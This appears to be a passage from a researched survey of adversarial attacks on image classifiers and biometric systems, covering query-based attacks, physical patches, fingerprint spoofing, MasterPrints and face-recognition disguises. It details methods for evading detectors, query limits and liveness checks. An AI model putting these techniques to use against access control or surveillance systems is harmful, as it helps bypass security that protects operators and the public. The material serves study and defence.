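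The first two rows count an attack as successful if the description of the crafted picture scores at least 0.3 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the intended one. Human judges, asked whether the answers matched the intended content, agreed with this measure in 93.7% of cases. The third row requires a score of 0.7. The attack can usually change the main subject of a model's description, but it much less often reproduces the details of the intended picture. It also needs a fairly large perturbation, up to 16 levels per colour value in the first three rows. Still, the success rate is only four to six points lower for an attacker who never contacts the target than for one who queries it 121 times per image.

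### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can submit inputs to the real detector does not need a surrogate model. In a score-based attack, the detector returns a score, and the attacker alters part of the input, resubmits it and keeps the change if the score moves toward the result they want. In a decision-based attack, the detector returns only its final answer, as many products do. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices as reasons for withholding scores.

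A final answer is much less informative, because most small changes to the input don't change it. The attacker therefore works at the boundary, where small changes do alter the answer. The search typically begins with any input that the detector already gets wrong, such as the original picture buried in noise. The answer changes somewhere between this input and the original. The attacker tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the distance between the two inputs.

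From this point $x_t$, the attacker tries $n$ small random steps and estimates the gradient from the answers:

$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_t+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of a step, $\delta$ sets its length, and $\phi$ is 1 if the detector is wrong after the step and −1 if it is right. The average shifts towards steps that produce an error and away from the others, so it points roughly towards the region where the detector errs. The attacker uses this direction to choose a better path, then searches for the boundary again and moves closer to the original picture.

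The first decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025). Later methods needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. Liu and colleagues reduced the number further by choosing a better starting direction and testing whole blocks of pixels together. They allowed each colour value to change by 5% of its range and counted any wrong label as a success. Their attack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of 200 images within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 97.5% within 1,000. HopSkipJump, a well-known earlier attack, reached 20.5% within 1,000. A network trained to resist crafted inputs was harder to fool, but the new attack still succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries.

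Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services. One version of their attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and took about 20 queries on average when it succeeded. Changing a label to any other label is the easiest goal, though, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causing a specific error is harder.

### What limits on queries do

Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. A person trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter risks a penalty each time the filter recognises it. A typical decision-based attack moves back and forth across the detector's decision boundary, so the detector flags about half of the queries.

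Salmani and colleagues use the example of X, where an account can post up to 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. If the limit is 10, an ordinary attack gets the account suspended after about 20 posts. Earlier researchers had designed stealthy attacks that approach the filter's decision boundary in small steps from the permitted side, so that the filter rarely flags them. Some of these attacks make about a million harmless queries for every hundred flagged ones. The flagged queries would get 10 accounts suspended, but the harmless ones would use up the daily limit of about 400 accounts.

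A better attack takes both costs into account. If a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as a harmless one, Salmani and colleagues divide each search interval in the ratio 1 to $c$ instead of in half, and test the point nearer the permitted side. For $c$ = 1,000, ordinary halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this search. Across whole attacks, their methods cut the cost by up to 40% in some settings. Rate limits and bans therefore raise the cost of an attack but do not rule it out, and a search that needs fewer queries lowers that cost.

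An operator can also look for the attacker's search, because its queries tend to resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes defences that compare each query with earlier ones and raise an alarm when too many are alike. Successive stills from a security camera are also alike, so these defences may flag an honest customer. They can also miss attackers who vary their queries. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one such defence, Blacklight, detected five of six older attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time. It detected their own attack in more than three quarters of cases, but in none after they added random noise to the queries.

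An attacker may have to make a new object and present it in person for each query to a physical detector. Most attackers therefore have to rely on transfer, or practise on another unit of the same product, where the operator's query limits do not apply.

### Going behind the sensor or through it

In the experiments so far, the researchers sent image files straight to a model. Anyone can do this with a service that accepts uploads, but a door camera or a fingerprint reader collects its own data. To give such a system exact pixel values, an attacker has to insert false data behind the sensor, as if the sensor had recorded it. This is called an injection attack. The attacker can instead put something in front of the sensor for it to record. In biometrics, showing the sensor a fake or altered body trait, such as a printed fingerprint, is called a presentation attack. Stickers on a road sign also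 work through the sensor.

Injection gives the attacker much finer control but requires access to the equipment or the network. Zhang and colleagues assume that a military opponent will have to alter physical objects, because altering the pixels would mean breaking into the other side's network. An opponent who could do that could also launch more destructive attacks. Access is easier when the attacker owns the sensor, for instance when a bank asks a customer to take a selfie with a phone.

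An attacker who has to go through the sensor can change only the object, and has little control over the background or the camera's position. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next if the object turns slightly or a cloud passes over the sun. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, treats the ability to work despite such changes as the defining feature of a physical attack.

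### Optimising over many views

One famous early example is a 3D-printed turtle. Anish Athalye and colleagues gave it a computed surface pattern, and an image classifier took it for a rifle. Their method, expectation over transformation, computes one pattern for a whole range of views:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{A}(t(x,p),\theta)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ is the object that carries it, and $t$ is a view drawn at random from a set $T$ of rotations, sizes, positions, perspectives and brightness levels. As before, $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the resulting image serves the attacker, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. Each step of the search simulates a new batch of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern.

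In an invented example, an object scores 1 point above a detector's threshold in each of five views. Pattern A lowers the score by 6 points in the front view but by only 0.5 in the other four. Pattern B lowers it by 2 points in every view. An attacker who considers only the front view chooses A, which evades the detector in that view alone. On average, though, A lowers the score by 1.6 points and B by 2, so an attacker who averages over the views chooses B, which evades the detector in all five.

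Without this remedy, the attack would overfit to one view. The same remedy improved transfer between models, where the attack had overfitted to one surrogate.

In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a colourful computed pattern that can fool a classifier when printed as a sticker and placed in the scene. Most earlier attacks on images made slight changes to every pixel. A patch changes only the part of the image it covers, but it can change that part as much as the attacker likes. It therefore suits an attacker who can place an object in view but cannot alter the camera's data. Other researchers soon extended patches from classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, to object detectors, which locate and label each thing in it. People can easily see a patch, but this hinders the attack only if somebody is watching and finds it suspicious.

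### Ink, distance and light

Printing changes a patch's colours, because printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can display. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digital patches with printed copies, as captured by a phone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. The colours differed even though the copies came from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. According to *TRAP* (2026), a patch optimised only on a computer generally stops working once printed, because the printer, the camera and the lighting all distort it.

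Attackers can account for these distortions in the search. They commonly add a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer cannot match. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) went further and restricted patches to colours measured from real ink. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time. The physical trials were too small to show whether printing had weakened the patch, because they established only that the real success rate was at most 13.3%.

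Distance weakens a patch by reducing the number of pixels that record it. A camera that records a 1-metre-wide object as 1,000 pixels across at 1 metre will record a square patch 40 centimetres wide as 200 pixels across at 2 metres, 40 at 10 metres and 10 at 40 metres. The patch's total pixel count falls from 40,000 to 1,600 to 100. Many systems also shrink each image before analysing it. If the system reduces images to a third of their width, the patch at 10 metres is about 13 pixels across when it reaches the model.

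Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. If the attack makes one pixel 8 levels brighter and the next 8 levels darker, the changes cancel out when the system averages them. Blur has a similar effect, and compression removes fine detail. Broad areas of colour survive better, which is why attackers often penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Viewing a patch at an angle compresses its pattern in one direction. A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide as it does from the front. Dim light reduces the differences between its colours, and glare can wipe out part of the pattern.

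Measurements generally show that printed patches become less effective with distance, as expected. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames from a phone camera. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds objects, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from zero to 9 metres. In RAND's drone flights, patches also stopped working once they became too small in the image.

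But getting closer does not always help the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a patch worn by a person worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. The study ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so the margin of error is wide. If a patch succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

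### How far a patch really works

Testing a patch by hand from every relevant position takes too long, and on a road it may be dangerous. Many researchers therefore paste a digital patch into photographs and stretch or rotate it. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) used a more realistic test. It reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from many photographs, attached a patch to a surface in each scene, and generated the views that a moving camera would record. The patch stayed the same in every view, as a real one would once attached.

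In a comparison with real photographs of patches in seven scenes, the method's success rates agreed with the physical ones to 99.3% on average, compared with 93.5% for pasted patches. Pasting kept the patch facing the camera more than a real surface would, so in close views from the side it could predict a high success rate when the physical patch almost never worked.

Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked from the position the attacker had computed them for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Optimising over views with realistic geometry widened this range. Penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes mainly affected how well the patch would print and how smooth it looked. The tests covered flat patches in mostly still scenes, so they do not show how well a patch on moving clothes would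 work.

Published success rates are also hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that many physical tests are unsystematic, and that the usual success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison. Its own test used life-sized cardboard figures, a screen to display the patches and controlled lighting. This setup makes comparisons between patches fairer, but it removes the printing errors and changing light an attacker would face outdoors.

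The attacker's goal determines how reliable a pattern has to be. An intruder at an unattended gate may need only one wrong decision and can shift position until the system makes it. Someone hiding from a video camera needs the pattern to work in almost every frame, from distances and angles that the camera's operator chooses.

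## Fingerprint readers and access control

A modern fingerprint reader runs two detectors in a row. A liveness detector scores how likely the image is to have come from a living finger, then a matcher scores how closely the image resembles a print on file. The liveness detector should reject a crude copy of an employee's finger, and the matcher should reject even an excellent copy of a stranger's.

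### From the sensor to the lock

When somebody enrols, the system stores one or more templates of each finger. A template is usually a list of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, with the position and direction of each. *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* (Casula, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to a fingerprint after enrolment and where an attacker can interfere. The table follows that description.

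| Stage | What happens there | How an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Records an image of the finger | Presentation attack with a fake or altered finger |
| Link behind the sensor | Carries the image to the liveness detector | Injection attack with a replayed or perturbed image |
| Liveness detector | Rejects images that look like fakes | Malware that changes its answer |
| Feature extractor | Finds the minutiae | Malware that supplies false features |
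| Template store | Holds the prints of permitted users | Theft, replacement or deletion of templates |
| Matcher | Compares the features with the stored ones, and opens the lock if the score passes a threshold | Malware, or false features sent over the link to it |

The sensor is the only part of a fingerprint system that every passer-by can reach. Casula and colleagues point out that an attacker gains little by injecting a perturbation on the link behind it. Anyone who controls that link can send a stolen image of the victim's real finger instead. At a door, a computed perturbation is therefore useful only if it still works when reproduced on a fake finger.

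Liveness detection, which standards call presentation attack detection, relies on hardware or software. Hardware methods add a device that measures something a fake lacks, such as sweat or blood pressure. Software methods look for traces of forgery in the ordinary image. Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) write in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics* that hardware usually catches more fakes, while software costs less and can also catch some injected images.

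A liveness detector has two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes it accepts as real, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real fingers it rejects as fake. A fake that gets past the liveness detector must still match an enrolled fingerprint, so the APCER alone overstates how often a fake would open a door.

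### Artificial fingers in 2002

*Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto et al., 2002) describes the best-known early experiment. The researchers presented cheap artificial fingers to 11 fingerprint devices, some with optical sensors and some with capacitive sensors, which measure electrical differences between ridges and valleys. The paper reports that all 11 accepted the fakes at "extremely high rates". The team copied some of the prints directly from living fingers and others from marks left on surfaces such as glass, which does not require the victim's cooperation.

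Manufacturers at the time usually did not disclose whether their devices checked for liveness. A matcher without such a check works as designed when it accepts an accurate copy of a fingerprint, because the copy has the right minutiae. The experiment therefore showed mainly that the devices lacked an effective liveness detector. A long-running competition has tried to measure how well liveness detectors resist attack in devices that have them.

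### The LivDet competitions

The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University started the International Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, or LivDet, in 2009 and have held it every two years since. In most editions, entrants received images of real and fake fingerprints, trained a detector on them and submitted it to the organisers, who tested it on new images. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) gives the average error rates of the three best entries in each edition.

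| Edition | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Real fingers rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 12.47% | 22.03% |
| 2011 | 26.97% | 23.52% |
| 2013 | 21.55% | 6.26% |
| 2015 | 6.89% | 5.94% |
| 2017 | 4.97% | 4.99% |
| 2019 | 4.75% | 4.15% |
| 2021 | 27.02% | 1.10% |

Unfamiliar fakes may not fully explain the rise in 2021, because they were not new to the test. The organisers had included some unseen materials in 2015, and from 2017 every fake in the test used a material absent from the training set. The best detectors still missed only about one fake in twenty. But the 2017 test was easier in other ways, because an inexperienced forger made some of its fakes and some of the people in it also appeared in the training data.

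In 2021 the organisers introduced ScreenSpoof, which copies a fingerprint from the traces a victim leaves on a phone screen. They also supplied a training set that lacked a whole family of materials found in the test. ScreenSpoof cannot explain all of the rise, because the three best entries also accepted 17.13% of the fakes made with a volunteer's cooperation, more than three times the 2019 figure. The test contained equal numbers of both kinds of fake, so these entries must have accepted about 37% of the ScreenSpoof fakes.

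Micheletto and colleagues attribute much of the remaining rise to the gap in the training set. One material appeared in both the 2019 and 2021 tests, and detectors did much worse on it in 2021, when they had trained on nothing like it. The submitted detectors also differed between the two years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, the result fits the earlier explanation that training leaves a model's score almost unconstrained wherever it has no examples. A detector trained on known fakes learns how those fakes differ from skin, but it doesn't have to learn what separates living fingers from every possible fake.

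The best entries of 2021 also rejected fewer real fingers than any before them. A building manager who tested them only on employees would have thought them the best detectors yet. The two trends may be connected, because a detector that accepts real fingers more readily will tend to accept fakes more readily too.

On the 2021 test, even newer detectors reject many real fingers when the threshold is tightened. Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, set the threshold so that only 1% of the fakes got through. Their detector then rejected 14.60% of real fingers, while the best earlier method they compared it with rejected 16.22%. Among real fingers with the least distinct ridges, their detector rejected 42.25%. At a busy entrance this would cause queues every morning, and people with faint ridges would be rejected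 most often.

An average over many kinds of fake also hides the worst case. A separate branch of LivDet tests complete devices with their own sensors. The best device in 2017 accepted 1.62% of fakes overall but 10% of those made from one material, and a device tested in 2015 accepted 6.29% overall but 28% of the kind it detected least well. An attacker who learns of such a weakness will use that material every time. The standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, therefore defines the APCER separately for each kind of fake.

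### Unfamiliar scanners and no training data

The 2023 competition also tested entries on unfamiliar scanners. Entrants received real and fake prints for two scanners, but only real prints for two others, whose make the organisers did not disclose. According to *LivDet2023* (2023), the 17 entries accepted an average of 14.91% of fakes on the known scanners and 39.58% on the unknown ones.

The gap between the known and unknown scanners comes from the unfamiliar scanner and the lack of fakes to train on, though the test cannot separate these two causes. The copying method does not explain the gap, even though all the fakes for the unknown scanners came from ScreenSpoof and those for the known scanners were a mixture. Averaged over the known scanners, the entries accepted about 15% of the ScreenSpoof fakes, almost the same as for the mixture.

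Results also varied widely between entries. On one of the unknown scanners, one entry accepted every fake and every real finger, so it no longer worked as a detector. An entry from Peking University accepted only 0.85% of the fakes on the same scanner and rejected 5.68% of the real fingers. Neither entry's designers had fakes from that scanner. A detector can therefore work on an unfamiliar scanner, but a buyer who tested these two only on real fingers could not have told which one worked.

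In 2025 the organisers supplied no training data, so entrants had to find their own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports on three entries for conventional scanners. The table shows Challenge 1, which combined liveness detection with matching.

| Entry | Fakes past liveness | Fakes past liveness and matching | Genuine users rejected by the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
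| JIIOV | 27.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

UNIFESP's 0.2% is worthless as a security result because the system rejected nearly everyone, including 99.7% of its genuine users. Dermalog's 96.2% is odd given its results in Challenge 2, which tested liveness detection together with speed and compactness. There, the Dermalog entry accepted only 1% to 3% of fakes made with cooperation, and 40% to 58% of the ScreenSpoof fakes. The difference suggests that something went wrong with the scoring in Challenge 1, and that 96.2% is a poor measure of what the underlying detector can recognise.

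In the most informative result, JIIOV's entry accepted about 7% of the fakes made with the finger owner's cooperation but 46% to 49% of the ScreenSpoof fakes, four years after that method first appeared in the competition.

Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar equipment by rejecting real fingers. Dermalog entered a second detector for fingerprints photographed with a phone. In Challenge 2 it was at least 95% accurate on three phone models but rejected 93% of real fingers on a fourth, a Huawei. Its training data included some of the sensors used in the test, but not the Huawei. Galbally and colleagues cite research in which error rates tripled on materials absent from the training data, and later results give no reason to think that figure is too high.

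### Computed perturbations on physical fakes

The forgers described so far tried to make good copies, and none of them computed an attack on the detector. Researchers in Cagliari and Naples asked whether the gradient methods from the earlier sections could improve a fake that a liveness detector already recognises.

In *On the transferability of adversarial perturbation attacks against fingerprint based authentication systems*, Marrone and Sansone (2021) computed perturbations for digital images on a surrogate liveness detector and submitted the perturbed images to a very different one. This is an injection attack, with the limited practical value already described. In *Fingerprint Adversarial Presentation Attack in the Physical Domain*, Marrone, Casula and colleagues (2021) then turned perturbed images into physical fakes and presented them to a real sensor. About 28% of the attacks got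 past the liveness detector in one try, and about 100% did within ten tries. The team also made physical copies without perturbation to measure how much of the effect came from the copying alone.

This first study was a proof of concept against a detector that the attackers knew completely. In 2024, Casula and colleagues extended the work to detectors the attackers did not know. They started with 248 images of fake prints that a known detector correctly rejected, and perturbed them until it classified them as real with high confidence.

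Making a perturbation that survives on a physical object is harder for a fingerprint than for a photograph of an animal. The known detector relied partly on specks in the image background, which a physical fake cannot reproduce in a controlled way. A perturbation that exploited the specks worked on a computer but was lost when the fake was made. The team therefore confined the changes to the ridges, but the ridges also carry the minutiae that the matcher needs. A stronger perturbation is more likely to survive on the fake, but also more likely to stop the fake from matching the victim's print.

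They then presented each physical fake to a scanner ten times, slightly varying the angle, position and pressure. The paper reports results under several protocols, and the percentages can't be compared across protocols.

| Protocol | Past liveness | Past liveness and matching |
|---|---|---|
| Known system, each presentation counted separately, best version of the attack | (no single figure) | 2.82% |
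| Known system, success if any of ten presentations works | More than 50% | More than 40% |
| Known system, seven kinds of fake tried in sequence | 64.40% | Almost 7% |
| Unknown systems, each presentation counted separately, worst case | 93.09% | 37.09% |

The first two rows must use different denominators. If 2.82% of all presentations succeed, then at most ten times that share of fakes, or 28.2%, can succeed at least once in ten presentations, but the reported figure is above 40%. The likely reason is that some perturbations failed even as digital images, so the team never made those fakes, and the protocols seem to count these failures differently. The attack would look weak if only the 7% figure were quoted and routine if only the 40% figure were.

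The last row comes from tests on eight algorithms that had competed in LivDet, four from 2019 and four from 2021. The worst result was for a 2021 entry that had been trained on fakes of the same material. It accepted 93.09% of the fakes made with one version of the attack, and 37.09% got past both liveness detection and matching. Although the matcher wasn't designed to stop fakes, it rejected about three in five of those that fooled the liveness detector, because they no longer matched the victim's fingerprint well enough.

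It is less clear how much of the 93.09% is due to the perturbation. Casula and colleagues compare these rates with each algorithm's errors on the ordinary LivDet fakes. Those are different objects, so some of the increase may come from how the new fakes were made. The other algorithms also varied a great deal in how vulnerable they were. Among the 2021 entries, the one using hand-designed image features was the least vulnerable, but a similar design from 2019 was vulnerable to every version of the attack.

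Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because some fakes scored as high as real fingers. Biggio and colleagues had predicted this for attackers who try to make a detector err with high confidence.

LivDet adopted a digital version of the attack in 2025. Orrù and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate, a standard image network retrained on fingerprints from 2015, and applied them to fakes from one scanner. The share of fakes that JIIOV's detector accepted rose by 13 to 47 percentage points in four of the seven groups tested. UNIFESP's detector accepted fewer fakes in six groups. Dermalog's often failed to extract any features from the perturbed images, up to 88% of the time in one group, which for an attacker amounts to a rejection. Orrù and colleagues describe their attack as relatively naive and expect better ones to do more damage.

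### What a second try is worth

A reader that allows several attempts gives the attacker several chances. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Marrone and colleagues measured a 28% success rate for a single try. If tries are independent, an attacker at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 96% chance in ten. At the 37.09% rate from the worst case in 2024, the chance in three tries is 75%.

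However, repeated tries with the same fake may not be independent. A flaw in the fake is present every time, the detector applies the same rule every time, and some people's fingers are easier to imitate than others'. Three hypothetical cases, all with an average success rate of 28% on the first try, show how much this matters.

| How success varies between fakes | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
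| Every fake passes 28% of the time | 28% | 63% | 96% |
| Half the fakes pass 56% of the time, the rest never | 28% | 46% | 50% |
| 28% of the fakes always pass, the rest never | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Marrone and colleagues' result of about 100% after ten tries is close to the first row. On that detector, success apparently depended less on which fake the attacker had than on how the fake happened to touch the sensor. An attacker can exploit this by changing the angle or pressure after each failure, and one who learns from the failures could do better than the formula predicts.

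Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a partial defence against this attack. A lock that demands a code after three failures reduces the attacker's chance of success from 96% to 63% in the first case and makes no difference in the last. These percentages cover only the liveness detector, since the 28% figure does not include matching.

### Prints that match many people

A MasterPrint is a real or synthetic fingerprint that matches many different people, much as a common password opens many accounts. Unlike the attacks described so far, it does not require a copy of a particular person's fingerprint, and it targets the matcher instead of the liveness detector.

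The weakness comes from the phone's small sensor, which captures only part of a fingertip. A partial print is less distinctive than a full one. Because users place a finger slightly differently each time, the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. With $n$ enrolled fingers and $k$ partial prints of each, a single touch has $n \times k$ chances to match.

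*MasterPrint*, by Roy, Memon and Ross, described this weakness in 2017. The usual measure of a matcher's strictness is its false match rate, the probability that it will wrongly match two prints from different fingers. Roy and colleagues set this rate to 0.1%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017). One MasterPrint then matched 1.4% of the partial prints but 10.6% of the people, because each person had 12 partial prints on file. If the 12 chances had been independent, the figure would have been nearly 16%. But the partial prints of one finger overlap, so a MasterPrint that fails against one tends to fail against the others.

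The first synthetic MasterPrints were only lists of minutiae. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images by searching computer-generated fingerprints for the one that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, wrongly matched to the most people. They used half of a collection of prints from 720 people for the search and the other half to test the result. For comparison, the second column of the table gives a calculation of how often an ordinary stranger's print would match somebody with 12 partial prints on file, if the 12 chances of a match were independent.

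| False match rate | Ordinary print | One earlier MasterPrint | Five earlier MasterPrints, tried in turn | One DeepMasterPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.88% | 6.88% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.60% | 30.69% | 22.50% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 33.40% | 77.92% | 76.67% |

The 77% in the bottom row is for a false match rate of 1%, but Bontrager and colleagues doubt that any fingerprint system runs at that rate. They consider 0.1% realistic. At 0.1%, one DeepMasterPrint matched 22.50% of people, about 19 times as many as an ordinary print would. At the strictest setting it matched 1.11% (four people out of 360) and did worse than the older method.

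The attack also transferred unevenly between matchers. Bontrager and colleagues tried prints developed for VeriFinger on two other matchers at a false match rate of 0.1%. A print based on images from a capacitive sensor matched only 2.78% of people on the first matcher and 3.61% on the second. A print based on ink impressions matched 23.06% and 0.83%, respectively. An attacker who does not know which matcher a phone uses could therefore keep the full advantage or lose most of it.

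These results all come from simulations, as Michigan State University's *Can mobile phones be secured with a fingerprint?* notes of the original MasterPrint work. Nobody in these studies used a physical MasterPrint to unlock a phone. Memon, one of the researchers, cautioned in NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* that the first results rest on matching by minutiae, which a given manufacturer may not use. A physical copy would also have to get past any liveness detector. If it kept its 22.50% match rate and the detector accepted 27% of fakes, as the best LivDet entries did in 2021, a single try would work about 6% of the time. At that rate, a thief who tried once on each of fifty stolen phones could expect to unlock about three.

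A shared door can also multiply the risk, because its reader may compare a print with those of everyone allowed to enter, while a phone compares it only with its owner's. For example, a door reader might have a small sensor, 100 enrolled employees with 12 partial prints each, and a false match rate of 0.01%. If the employees' chances of matching were independent, a DeepMasterPrint that matches 1.11% of people would have a 67% chance of matching at least one of them, and even an ordinary stranger's finger would have about an 11% chance. Such a door needs a larger sensor and a much stricter matcher, or the system can require a card, a code or a second biometric first, so that the reader compares the print with only one person's.

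## Face recognition at gates and in remote identity checks

A face recognition system can compare a person with one record, as a phone does with its owner's fingerprint, or search many records, as the lock on a shared door does. The same matching software can do both, but attackers have different goals in each case.

### From a face to a score

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) divides face recognition into four steps. The system finds a face in the picture, aligns its eyes, nose and mouth, extracts its features and compares them with stored ones. In current systems, a deep network extracts the features by turning the face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. No single number means anything as definite as a minutia in a fingerprint. The network is just trained to give similar lists to photographs of the same person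 and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people.

A common similarity score for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A hypothetical system with a threshold of 0.4 would accept a traveller whose live picture scores 0.7 against their own passport photograph and reject a stranger who scores 0.05.

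To pass as the passport's owner, the stranger has to raise their score from 0.05 to above 0.4 by moving their embedding towards the owner's. A person who wants to avoid recognition can move their embedding in any direction that lowers their own score from 0.7 to below 0.4. They can also stop the system from finding a face at all. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) calls passing as someone else "impersonation" and avoiding recognition "dodging".

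### One record or ten thousand

An attacker at a passport gate needs a false match, because a disguise that only prevents recognition leaves the gate shut and brings an officer to look. A wanted person can evade a watchlist camera by causing a missed match, which triggers no alert, so nobody learns of the error. If the camera makes a false match, the police may stop an innocent passer-by.

The risk of a false match grows with the number of records searched, as it does at a shared fingerprint reader. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running test of altered passport photographs, sets the threshold for one-to-one matching so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people gives a false match. If a camera used that threshold to search a list of 10,000 people, and the comparisons were independent, 63% of passers-by who were not on the list would set off an alarm.

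A watchlist therefore needs a much stricter threshold. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2022 British police study, which estimated that 0.002% of passers-by would trigger a false alarm with a list of 1,000 people, and 0.017% with a list of 10,000. Both figures equal roughly one false match per 50 to 60 million comparisons. A stricter threshold also makes it easier for a wanted person to hide, because a disguise does not have to lower the match score as far.

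The system in that study recognised 89% of the people it was looking for. Petrelli and colleagues call this an impressive increase over a British trial in 2018, in which only 8 of 42 matches were correct. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the first is the share of listed people the system found and the second is the share of alarms that were right. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on its watchlist of 10,000. At the 2022 rates, the camera would find about nine of the ten and raise about 17 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be right.

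### Patterned eyeglass frames

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues carried out the first physical attack on face recognition by computing a pattern for a pair of eyeglass frames. They printed the pattern and fixed it to ordinary glasses, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes. The search for the pattern $r$ had the form

$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{x\in X}\text{loss}\big(f(x+r),\,l\big)+\kappa_1\,\text{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\text{NPS}(r)$$

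The first term sums the loss over a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer, and is small when the network $f$ gives the wearer the name $l$ that the attacker wants. TV and NPS are the usual penalties for abrupt changes and unprintable colours, weighted by $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition maximises the loss for their own name instead.

The frames fooled the network, but they looked odd. Sharif's group later trained a generative network on pictures of real glasses so that the patterns would look more ordinary. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), wearers of the newer glasses passed as the chosen person in 67.58% of video frames on average, and they succeeded more often at avoiding recognition.

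These rates do not apply to a modern gate. The loss in the formula suits a network that picks a name from a fixed list, where the pattern only has to make one wrong name more likely than the others. A gate can also return no match, so the impostor's match score has to exceed the gate's threshold.

Since the eyeglass frames, other researchers have put computed patterns on medical bandages and face masks (*Face De-Identification*, 2026). Israeli researchers reported that people in patterned fabric masks evaded recognition more than 96% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *New adversarial mask designs evade facial recognition systems*.

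Tests with make-up give the clearest evidence that computing the attack pattern matters. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), two cameras filmed people under conditions meant to resemble live surveillance, and the attackers did not know the recognition model. The system identified bare-faced participants in 47.57% of frames. Random make-up in a similar natural style reduced this to 33.73%, and computed make-up reduced it to 1.22%. However, this was a weak test of the attack because the system already failed to identify bare faces in more than half of the frames.

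### Disguises against newer software

Designers have also sold or exhibited anti-surveillance clothing, sometimes with sweeping claims. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) repeats the claim that a mask called Incognito makes its wearer's face undetectable to the algorithms in public surveillance cameras. The same survey describes a computed mask pattern that caused a detector to miss the wearer's face and find one in the pattern instead. That detector used hand-designed features from before deep learning, so its failure is weak evidence about current detectors.

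Petrelli and colleagues tested whether disguises keep working as face recognition software improves. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas for disguises without considering how face recognition works. The team tried 50 of them, found 19 that worked on 2021 models, and made seven disguises for volunteers to wear. In the main experiment, 39 people walked towards a camera placed as it would be at an access gate. The team analysed the videos in 2023 with models available at the end of 2022, then ran the same videos through three newer models in January 2024.

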